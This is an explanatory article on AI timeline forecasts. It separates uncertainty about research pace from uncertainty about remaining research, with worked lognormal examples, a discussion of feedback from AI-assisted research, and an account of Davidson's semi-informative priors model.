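# Research pace and remaining research as separate uncertainties in AI forecasts

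## What a timeline forecast estimates

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies make these forecasts, and governments and funders use them to decide what to prepare for first. The methods range from questionnaires to detailed computer models.

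A full forecast consists of a milestone and a probability distribution over dates. The milestone is the achievement being forecast, and the distribution gives the chance that it arrives in each year. A distribution is awkward to quote, so most forecasters give a number or two from it. The median is the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The 80% interval is the range of dates they think has an 80% chance of containing the true date.

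These summary numbers can mislead. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI soon. Kokotajlo's most likely single year for AI that equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, four years after the paper's publication, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord objects that almost anyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean roughly three to five, when Kokotajlo means that it could be next year or more than two decades away.

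### The milestones

Forecasters aim at different targets, and a date means little without the target attached. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, list eight definitions of advanced AI. A handful of milestones come up again and again:

- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is, roughly, AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields.
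- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** is a term from surveys of AI researchers. In the wording that Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, it arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labour (FAOL)**, from the same surveys, is the point at which machines could take over every occupation completely.
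- **Transformative AI (TAI)** is AI with an effect on society comparable to the industrial revolution.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the milestone in Kokotajlo's forecast above.
- **Automated Coder** is a narrower target, which the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses in its model. It is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

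Some timeline forecasts concern what a system can do and others concern its effects on the world, which can come many years later. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects jobs or security. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so the lag may be shorter for AI. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

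A forecast may also be conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible and no government slows it. The project acknowledges that it had not been clear about this before, and that some of its forecasters' assumptions had differed from what its documentation implied.

Forecasts in 2026 cover a wide range. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, while users of the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of about 2033 for a target easier than most definitions of AGI. They also report a median of 2047 for HLMI from the latest large survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023. Ord, in Forethought's essay, gives transformative AI a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters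 Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, also said 2047. This was the estimated date for AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100.

### Pace, remaining work and the map

Different targets account for some of that range. Much of the rest comes from two quantities that every forecast date combines: research pace and remaining work. Research pace is how much progress the field makes towards the milestone per year, in some stated unit. Remaining work is how much progress is still needed to reach the milestone, in the same unit.

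Suppose a walker sets out for a town she has never visited. Her speed changes with the slope and the weather, but she can estimate it fairly well by timing herself between two landmarks. She has to read the distance off a map. If the map shows 12 km and she walks at 4 km an hour, she can expect the trip to take three hours. If the map is good, most of her uncertainty is about her speed. If it is old, a bridge on the route may have collapsed or a new road may cut off a long bend, and she can't learn about either by timing herself more carefully.

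A forecaster's map of the remaining work might be a list of abilities that AI lacks, or a threshold on some scale, such as the amount of computation needed to train a system that reaches the milestone. Forecasters have past measurements of the pace of research, which they can extend into the future, although the pace may change, and AI that helps with AI research could change it a great deal. Nobody has comparable measurements of the remaining work, because measuring it properly would mean knowing what reaching the milestone requires.

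Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, drew a related distinction between "grind" and "insight". Grind is progress through hard work and money, and people can forecast it tolerably well. Video game publishers, for example, often announce release dates that are too optimistic, but seldom absurdly so. Insight is harder to forecast. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that was then unproved. They at least knew what the problem was, whereas if AI needs insights, Armstrong and Sotala pointed out, nobody knows which ones. They concluded that a forecast based on grind deserves trust only if the forecaster can show that grind is enough, and they found that many forecasters had not tried to show this.

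### Four ways the map can be wrong

A remaining research problem may be larger or smaller than the forecaster thought. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI systems reached the gold standard that year. The forecasters may have overestimated how large an obstacle competition mathematics was, or they may have judged the obstacle correctly and underestimated the pace of research. Either error would explain the result equally well, so a surprising date does not by itself show which estimate was wrong.

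A forecast may leave out some of the necessary work altogether. For example, part of the AI Futures Project's model estimates how fast AI would improve once AI systems were doing the research. Until recently, that part left out the time it takes to retrain an AI system with each new algorithm. Including it made very fast improvement less likely. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds in a footnote that there may be similar omissions the forecasters have not thought of yet. Such omissions are unknown unknowns, as opposed to factors that forecasters know to be uncertain and can at least put a range on.

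Conversely, research that a forecaster expects to be necessary may prove unnecessary. For years the best image-recognition systems were convolutional networks, whose designers built in assumptions about pictures, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together. A forecaster could reasonably have listed better built-in assumptions among the things machine vision still needed. According to Shah and colleagues, however, transformers, a more general design with fewer such assumptions, overtook convolutional networks once researchers trained them on far more than the one million images in the standard ImageNet collection. A forecaster who removed better assumptions from the list would therefore have had to raise the estimate of how much data was needed.

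Finally, the end point of a forecast may be badly defined. Ord offers three signs that AI has become transformative: it could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* objected that these could arrive years apart, and that a careful forecaster would end up with three separate forecasts. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is also inconsistent, giving two definitions of HLMI that imply very different amounts of remaining research. One chapter defines it as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human, a wording from an older survey, while the summary defines it as machines that outperform humans at every task.

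Ord gives a reasonable defence of vague end points. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers cannot say at which step they entered the cloud, but they could still sensibly plan for it from the valley. The vagueness matters more as AGI gets closer, and Forethought's essay cites a February 2026 article in *Nature* that already argued existing AI should count as AGI.

These errors can make a forecast too early or too late. Unlisted work always pushes the estimate of remaining research too low, but unnecessary items push it too high, and misjudging the sizes of items or the end point can shift it either way. Researchers may also find a shortcut that nobody foresaw. Past forecasts have missed in both directions. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, as Shah and colleagues recall, while the superforecasters who all but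 ruled out the Olympiad gold underestimated progress.

Forecasting from the details of the case is called the inside view, and forecasting from how similar cases turned out is called the outside view. Shah and colleagues classify Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on transformative AI, which starts from estimates of how much computation the human brain performs, as an inside view. They classify a 2021 estimate by Tom Davidson, which leaves aside every specific route by which AI might develop, as an outside view. The outside view is attractive because the time that past projects took includes whatever their planners forgot to list. But the forecaster has to decide which past projects count as similar, and few closely resemble the development of AGI.

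### What a single date leaves out

One objection to single-date forecasts is that they merge uncertainty about the pace of research with uncertainty about how much research remains, which is harder to see and responds to different evidence. Two people could both give 2035 as their median for AGI for different reasons. One thinks that little is left to do but expects shortages of chips, electricity and money to make progress very slow. The other expects very fast progress but thinks that several discoveries are still missing, and cannot name them all. Cheap new data centres would bring the first person's date forward by years but might hardly move the second's. A machine that learned unfamiliar skills as quickly as a person does might bring the second person's date forward by years but hardly move the first's. Anyone who knows only the two dates cannot tell which evidence should change either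 forecast, or by how much.

Forecasters do disagree about what research remains. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, one point of dispute was whether AI must become much better at transfer learning, the ability to apply what it learned on one task to another. Erdil gave substantial probability to lasting deficiencies that would stop AI from fully automating AI research. Cotra thought developers could probably get around weak transfer by training AI directly on the research work. Measuring the current pace of research would not settle whether better transfer learning is needed. All three agreed, however, that a marked improvement in it would shorten their timelines substantially.

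The same difficulty arises when one person's date moves. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that he and his colleague Eli Lifland had moved their AGI dates later during 2025 before moving them earlier in 2026. The forecasters publish their reasons, but people who repeat only the new date leave those reasons out, and the date alone does not show whether the field had sped up or less research seemed to remain.

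The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues comes close to separating research pace from remaining research, but then combines them. Its "capability crux", arguably the central disagreement in the field, contains two questions: whether the current trajectory of improvement will continue, and whether that trajectory leads to AGI. The review describes both as questions about the distance between the present and AGI. But the first is largely about pace, and someone could be confident of its answer while having no idea about the second.

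A good reply to the charge is that it applies to headlines, while the better models already separate research pace from remaining research. The simplest version of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 model has three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently makes software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The doubling time is a research pace and the gap between 2 and 20 is the remaining work, so a critic can accept one and dispute the other.

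But a model can only separate the quantities it includes. The original version of this model based its target on the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The forecasters now say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They had a good measure of the pace of progress but no agreed end point. The speed-up measure is their attempt to fix this, and they think its end point is much less uncertain.

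The forecasters use judgement to account for whatever the model still leaves out. An earlier model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger coding milestone. Lifland moved that date to 2030 to allow for unknown unknowns, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. He also lengthens the new model's timeline, but by less, because the group has tested that model more thoroughly. His co-author Brendan Halstead lowers the new model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% for several reasons, including unknown unknowns. These corrections are modest, and the model can't be used to check whether they are large enough.

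## How pace and remaining work combine into a date

The walker divided the distance on her map by her speed. An AI forecaster does the same division with much less certain numbers:

waiting time = remaining work ÷ research pace

A convenient unit for measuring pace and remaining work is the progress the field makes in a year at today's pace. If ten units of work remain, the milestone is ten years away if the pace stays at today's level. A pace of 1.5 means the field is moving 50% faster than it does today. The pace in the formula is the average over the whole wait, so forecasters have to predict it, although they can measure today's pace.

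The AI Futures Project used this division almost literally in August 2026. Its forecasters took the sequence of events in their scenario *AI 2027* as fixed, estimated how fast the world was moving through it, and stretched the remaining timeline to match. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. The forecasters first check that events are still roughly following the scenario, but that check covers only what has already happened, so they are assuming that the scenario is also right about the remaining steps.

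### A worked example

People tend to misjudge quantities like these by a multiple rather than a fixed amount. If someone estimates that ten years of work remain, the true figure could be thirty, but it can't be negative. The lognormal distribution suits this kind of uncertainty. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed, so it is as likely to be more than twice its median as less than half of it.

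Logarithms also turn division into subtraction. Write T for the waiting time, W for remaining work and P for research pace:

ln T = ln W − ln P

Suppose that W and P are independent, meaning that learning one would tell the forecaster nothing about the other. Then their variances, the standard measure of spread, add up:

Var(ln T) = Var(ln W) + Var(ln P)

The variances add even though the logarithms subtract, because an error in the pace spreads out the answer whichever way it points.

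Now suppose that remaining work has a median of 10 years at today's pace, with an 80% interval that extends a factor of 3 either way, from 3.3 to 30 years. Suppose also that research pace has a median equal to today's, with an 80% interval that extends a factor of 1.5 either way. The factor of 1.5 is about how uncertain outsiders are about the current pace at one leading company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR put progress at Anthropic at about twice its historical rate and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The factor of 3 for remaining work is only an assumption.

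On a bell curve, an 80% interval always ends 1.28 standard deviations from the middle. That number cancels out, so the factors can go straight into the sum:

(ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)² = 1.207 + 0.164 = 1.371

The square root of 1.371 is 1.171, and e raised to that power is about 3.2. The 80% interval for the wait therefore runs from about 3.1 years (10 ÷ 3.2) to about 32 years (10 × 3.2). Remaining work accounts for 1.207 of the 1.371, or 88% of the variance.

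If this forecaster knew the exact pace for the whole wait, the interval would narrow only to 3.3–30 years. If they knew exactly how much work remained, it would narrow to 6.7–15 years. The larger uncertainty dominates because the calculation squares both before adding them. The table shows how this depends on the assumed factor.

| Factor either way for remaining work | 80% interval for the wait | Interval with the pace known exactly | Share of variance from remaining work |
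|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.6 to 17.7 years | 6.7 to 15 years | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5 to 22.3 years | 5 to 20 years | 75% |
| 3 | 3.1 to 32 years | 3.3 to 30 years | 88% |
| 10 | 1.0 to 104 years | 1 to 100 years | 97% |

The 88% figure follows from assuming that we know the remaining research less precisely than the pace. A forecaster who believes their estimate of the remaining research is accurate to within a factor of 1.5 has equal reason to study both.

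### Why the date recedes

Suppose the forecaster in the example knows the pace exactly, and it never changes. Five years go by and the milestone has not arrived. At the start, the forecaster gave a 21% chance that less than five years of work remained. That possibility is now ruled out, so its probability shifts to the longer waits. The median total wait, counted from the original forecast, rises from 10 years to about 12.6, even though research went exactly as fast as predicted.

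The median arrival date moves later as years pass without arrival. After ten years, the median total wait is 17.8 years, and after twenty it is 29.3. So after two decades of steady progress, the forecaster still expects to wait about nine more years, hardly less than at the beginning. Laplace's rule of succession, which Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* applies to AGI, and Lindy's law also give longer remaining waits as the time already waited grows, without using any estimate of the remaining research.

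None of this makes the first forecast biased. The milestone would have arrived within the five years in about one case in five, and those early arrivals balance the slips in the other four. But anyone who follows a single forecast will probably see it slip, and may wrongly conclude that progress has slowed or that the forecaster was careless. Carelessness is possible, since a forecast that leaves out half the remaining work will also slip, but the slip alone doesn't distinguish that mistake from bad luck after a sound estimate.

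The two uncertainties also shrink at very different speeds. Each year of research gives a new estimate of the pace. If each new estimate, like the original, is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way, and the errors are independent, then after five years the forecaster can average six estimates and cut the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.18.

Unlike pace, remaining work can't be measured each year. The absence of the milestone rules out small amounts of total work but gives almost no evidence about large ones. In the example, five years without the milestone raise the lower end of the 80% interval for total work from 3.3 to 6.2 years, and the upper end from 30 to 33.5. Subtracting the five years of work already done leaves an interval of 1.2 to 28.5 years for the remaining work. The top of that interval is 24 times the bottom, up from 9 times at the start.

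Forecasters can look for other evidence about remaining work, such as abilities that AI has acquired or new obstacles, but this evidence comes irregularly and takes judgment to interpret. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters could estimate how fast coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers) was growing by using surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. They could not use surveys to estimate how large the uplift would be at the Automated Coder, because no company has one yet. Instead, they took the 32-fold figure from their full model and lowered it to 20, reasoning that the model ignores ways in which AI can do coding tasks less efficiently than people.

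Research pace can still surprise people. Less than three months after that update, METR's findings implied that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. According to Lifland and colleagues, even the most aggressive of the forecasters' model-based distributions had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4%. The forecasters found out within months that their estimate of the pace was badly off, but they could be just as wrong about the remaining work for many years before finding out.

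When a reader asked whether a year of new data should make its forecast less uncertain, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but not in every case. If the milestone looked nearer than before, or no further away, the forecasters would probably be slightly more confident. If it looked more distant, they might be less confident, because the uncertainty would spread over more years. This is partly because of the shape of the distribution, as in the example above. It is also because they expect computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly in later years, so each extra piece of work would take longer.

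The dates they gave in August 2026 for the Automated Coder fit that description. Each forecaster gave a date with a 10% chance of arrival by then, a median, and a date with a 90% chance. Daniel Kokotajlo's were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Measured from August 2026, his median is 15 months away, with a factor of about 3 either way, much like the lognormal example on a shorter scale. Eli Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. The two nearly agree about how soon the milestone could come, with early dates only five months apart, but their late dates are forty years apart. Lifland's late date is about 13 times as far away as his median, so a lognormal distribution with a factor of 3 would be much too narrow for him.

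### Changing the yardstick

All of this assumes that remaining work and research pace are separate. A critic could object that the division depends on how the forecaster chooses to measure progress.

Unlike converting years to months, switching from one measure of progress to another can change a forecast, as the AI Futures Project found when it moved from time horizons to coding uplift. Its forecasters could measure the present time horizon fairly well, but they had no agreed end point and were unsure whether each doubling of the horizon would be easier than the last. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the researcher Thomas Kwa points out that the parameter for doubling difficulty alone could move the forecast date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

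When a forecast is based on coding uplift, changing the required uplift changes the forecast date only slightly. On Kokotajlo's estimates, the gain over working without AI (uplift minus one) has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings of five months each, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the forecast date is May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months.

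The wait also depends on the starting uplift, which is uncertain. Kokotajlo's evidence for present uplift ranged from 1.04, the low figure from an experiment by METR, to 4, from the employee survey. He treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. The same calculation gives a wait of 44 months if uplift starts at 1.04 and 13 months if it starts at 4.

The new yardstick moved much of the uncertainty about remaining work from the end point to the present level. Remaining work is the gap between the two, so uncertainty about the present level is still uncertainty about remaining work, not about pace.

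The parameter that Kwa criticises is a better example for the critic. If later doublings of the time horizon are easier, a forecaster can say either that research speeds up or that the later doublings contain less work. Both descriptions fit the same facts and give the same date, but the first treats the uncertainty as being about pace and the second treats it as being about the remaining work.

Sometimes two measures of AI progress disagree about both pace and remaining work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures from real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon is 33 times the one OpenAI measured and 41 times the one Google measured. A factor of 33 is about five doublings of remaining work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June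 and October than the projections implied, so the pace differs as well. Because the two measures track different things, the forecaster has to decide which is more relevant to the milestone.

Switching to a different measure of progress should not by itself change the forecast date, so comparing dates across measures is a useful check. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project compared forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, and got similar dates from all three. The agreement is encouraging, but the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

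Readers therefore can't interpret a figure such as 88% unless the forecaster states the unit. Once the unit is fixed, it is still useful to ask whether the pace or the remaining work is less certain.

### Faster progress or a shorter route?

Better algorithms are also hard to classify. An improved training method lets developers reach the same result with less computation, which could mean either that research has moved faster or that there is less left to do.

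Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, counts an algorithmic improvement as progress. She multiplies such improvements, which Anthropic has sometimes called compute multipliers, by the computation used in training to get effective compute. One could just as well count FLOP, the raw number of operations, and say that the improvement has lowered the number required.

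Suppose that, with today's algorithms, a milestone needs 1,000 times as much training computation as today's largest system used. Training runs grow fourfold each year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for any given result by a factor of 2.5 each year. Counting in effective compute means multiplying the two rates, which gives tenfold progress a year and closes the gap of 1,000 in three years. Counting in FLOP also gives three years, because by then training runs are 64 times as large as today's and the requirement has fallen from 1,000 times to 64 times today's level.

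Mixing the two methods causes errors. A forecaster who uses the tenfold pace and also lets the requirement fall counts algorithmic progress twice and gets a wait of about 2.1 years. One who counts only FLOP and forgets that the requirement falls leaves that progress out and gets five years. The objection is therefore mostly about bookkeeping, since the forecaster has to count each improvement once and say whether it is in the pace or the requirement.

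Some improvements, however, can't be converted into effective compute. The AI Futures Project notes that effective compute requires some other measure of capability, since it depends on how much computation gives an "equal capability level". If a new method does something that the old one couldn't do at any scale, no finite multiplier describes the gain. It is more natural to say that researchers have completed part of the remaining research, perhaps a part that nobody had listed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on methods that only emerge as training runs get larger. The contribution of algorithms would then depend on the growth of computing power, and a forecaster could not estimate the two separately.

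### When progress changes the pace

AI now does part of AI research, so the pace of research depends on how much of the work is already done. The ratio assumes that pace is independent of the remaining work. This objection is more serious than the others.

A simple model shows why. The unit of work is a year's progress at today's pace, and each completed unit raises the pace by a fixed fraction *a* of today's pace. If *a* is 10%, the field moves twice as fast as today after completing ten units. The waiting time in years is ln(1 + *a*W) ÷ *a*, where W is the remaining work as before.

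| Remaining work, in years at today's pace | Wait with no feedback | Wait if each unit adds 10% | Wait if each unit adds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 3.3 years | 2.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 6.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 30 | 30 years | 13.9 years | 7.7 years |

With feedback, errors in the estimate of remaining work change the forecast date less. The longest wait in the table is nine times the shortest without feedback, but only a little over three times the shortest with the strongest feedback. This is because progress compounds like interest, so most of it comes late.

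But nobody knows *a*, and its importance depends on how much work is left. The difference between no feedback and strong feedback is one year if 3.3 units remain and 22 years if 30 remain. It no longer makes sense to add a variance for work to a variance for pace, because each uncertainty changes the size of the other.

Feedback also has to overcome diminishing returns. Cotra points out that researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new compute multiplier takes more labour than the last. If AI doubles the pace of progress, researchers get through the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help them more and more to keep the pace doubled.

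METR's model includes both forces. Kwa assumes that people work only on the research tasks that AI cannot yet do. When AI can do half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and when it can do 99%, each gets a hundred times as much. Output rises by much less, because experiments also need computing power. With an exponent of 0.2 on labour, near the middle of Kwa's range, a hundred times the labour gives about 2.5 times the research output. Another exponent makes each further gain in software efficiency harder to achieve. The share of tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.

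Software efficiency therefore enters the model twice. It helps determine how much of the research AI has already automated, and that share helps determine how fast software improves. Even so, Kwa names two key uncertainties, one about pace (how to measure algorithmic progress) and one about the map from effective compute to automation of real tasks. His range for the map is wide. Getting from 50% to 99% automation could take about 1,000 times more effective compute or about 240 million times more. At the growth rate he assumes for January 2026, roughly 13-fold a year, those increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years respectively. The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. The parameters that delay it most are how slowly effective compute translates into automation and how quickly software improvements get harder to find.

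Feedback also undermines the assumption that pace and remaining work are independent. After METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Davidson concluded both that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought and that the field was moving towards it faster. When the same evidence lowers the estimate of remaining work and raises the estimate of pace, errors in the two estimates reinforce each other. In the worked example, a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of remaining work and pace would widen the 80% interval from 3.1–32 years to 2.6–38 years.

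He breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The evidence from Anthropic made him think the first stage was much stronger than he had believed, the third a bit stronger and the second only slightly. Progress had roughly doubled while training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. It doesn't rule out a limit that takes effect later, at several times today's pace, and measuring today's pace more precisely can't settle whether such a limit exists.

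Feedback may matter less for short forecasts than the argument about it suggests. Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. A straight-line extrapolation with no further acceleration gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they included uncertainty about the parameters. Their full model, restricted to cases that matched the speed-up implied by METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. That is only five to seven months earlier, and part of the difference comes from a higher assumed starting level rather than from feedback. The small model likewise implies that feedback matters less when little work remains.

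Feedback therefore leaves the forecaster with three things to estimate: today's pace, the remaining work, and how the pace will change as the work gets done. The simple variance split works only when the third has little effect. Even with feedback, evidence about pace cannot replace evidence about the remaining work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research has sped up but objects to the next step, from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that matches top experts in nearly everything. People with long timelines argue that this step depends on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. Tadepalli is undecided about that, but notes that METR studied only the automation of AI research. METR's report therefore gives people who already expected progress to stall at this step no evidence about whether it will.

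## Estimates from base rates

A forecaster who distrusts every account of what research remains can take the outside view and start from base rates, meaning how often something happens in cases that look similar. The forecast also depends on how much effort has already gone into AI and how fast that effort is growing.

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) is the most thorough attempt of this kind for AGI, which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Every year since then, this person has heard only how much effort researchers put in and that they had not built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end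 of 2036.

### From sunrises to AGI

The simplest answer uses a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to calculate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and took every value of that chance between 0 and 1 to be equally likely at the start. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the observer had seen one sunrise and one day without a sunrise before the counting began.

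For AGI, each year counts as a trial, which fails if AGI isn't developed that year. After 64 failures between 1956 and 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance over the sixteen years to 2036.

For research starting in 1956, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Using months instead of years raises the ten-year chance to 99%. The rule doesn't account for how rarely ambitious research projects succeed in their first year.

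Davidson keeps the structure but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The trial is the amount of effort that counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year.
- The start time is when attempts begin to count. The forecaster ignores any failures before it.
- The first-trial probability is the chance that the very first attempt succeeds.
- The number of virtual successes sets how quickly failure lowers the forecaster's hopes. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, fifty failures lower the chance for the next trial to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and only to 1/105 with ten.

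Davidson favours between half a virtual success and one, and mostly uses one. The mathematics is then short. Write the first-trial probability as 1/X. After n failures, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(X + n). To get the chance that the next m trials all fail, multiply their separate chances of failing. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves (X − 1 + n)/(X − 1 + n + m). So:

chance of success in the next m trials = m ÷ (X − 1 + n + m)

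Laplace's rule is the case X = 2, which gives 16 ÷ (1 + 64 + 16), or 20%. Davidson's central choice is X = 300, which gives 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%.

The term X − 1 is the median number of trials the forecaster expected at the outset. The formula adds this expected difficulty, here 299 years, to the 64 years of experience. It therefore separates the remaining work, which is an uncertain number of trials, from the research pace, which is the number of trials per year.

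### Where the 300 comes from

Davidson listed eleven major technologies that scientific fields had set out to build and succeeded in building, in a median time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he lowered the chance of success to 25% within a century, which gives X = 300. A more optimistic reading, 50% within fifty years, gives X = 50. He also looked at technologies that transformed work and society, which are so rare that the first-trial probability should be below about 1/130. His best data were on notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year, but he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

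He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and accepts anything from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance by 2036. Epoch AI likewise considers the choice of comparison cases the most important part of the method.

The record of failure matters less than one might expect. With X = 1000, sixteen years of research have a 1.6% chance of success if nobody has tried before, and a 1.5% chance after 64 years of failure. Anyone who gives AGI about a 1% chance by 2036 cannot justify that estimate by pointing to the failures since 1956. They must have believed, even before the first attempt, that AGI would probably take many centuries.

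So the method does include a rough estimate of the total work. The forecaster makes that estimate by deciding what kind of project AGI is, without listing its parts.

### Counting researchers and computation

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort in a fast-growing field, so Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. He uses percentages because his uncertainty about how much research AGI will need spans several orders of magnitude. If the number of researchers grows by a steady percentage each year, every year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

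He took growth of 4.3% a year, the average for American research as a whole, as typical. For AI he used 11%, based on counts of published papers. On those figures, AI gets through about 2.6 ordinary years of research in each calendar year. The 64 years to 2020 count as 164, and the sixteen years to 2036 count as 41:

41 ÷ (299 + 164 + 41) = 8%

The extra failures lower the estimate, but the extra attempts still to come raise it by more, because the 299 stays the same.

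In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson's central estimate here is 15%, but it depends partly on assumptions about what research remains. He averaged four methods, three of which use estimates of the computation performed by brains or by evolution, as the biological-anchors report does. He admits that this departs somewhat from the spirit of the exercise. He also gave half the weight to a very recent start time, which excludes most of the failed trials. The method that uses no biological estimates gives about 10%.

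To combine the versions, he gave 30% weight to each and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then reduced the weight of any version that made AGI likely before 2020. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% if every choice is cautious to 18% if every choice is bold.

These figures don't account for what happened in the early 2020s. Davidson noted that a reader who looked at the AI systems of 2020 might rule out AGI before 2025, which would lower the 8% to 4.6%. That year has now passed, so unless existing systems already count as AGI, 4.6% is closer to what the method would give today.

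AI systems have improved enormously since 2020, yet the estimate has gone down. The method treats years of rapid improvement the same as years of stagnation, because both end without AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought that ignoring the state of the technology made his near-term probabilities too high, since AI was visibly far from AGI. Ignoring it now probably makes them too low.

### When several goals must all be met

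AGI might need several separate achievements, such as human-level vision, planning and social skills. Davidson models each of them with the same formula and multiplies the chances together. Suppose that researchers have worked on every goal since 1956, and give each one Laplace's very generous odds:

| Goals still unmet in 2020 | Chance of meeting all by 2036 | Chance of meeting all by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
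| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |

Three unmet goals are enough to push the chance by 2036 below 1%.

The result is very different if the forecaster knows that AGI requires achieving many goals but not how many remain. This forecaster can't rule out that 99 of a hundred goals are already complete. With a hundred goals, Davidson's central estimate for calendar years rises from 4.2% to 6.9%, because he fixes the chance of success in the first century of research at about 25%. Having to achieve a hundred goals makes success in the first few decades almost impossible, so more of that 25% has to fall later in the century.

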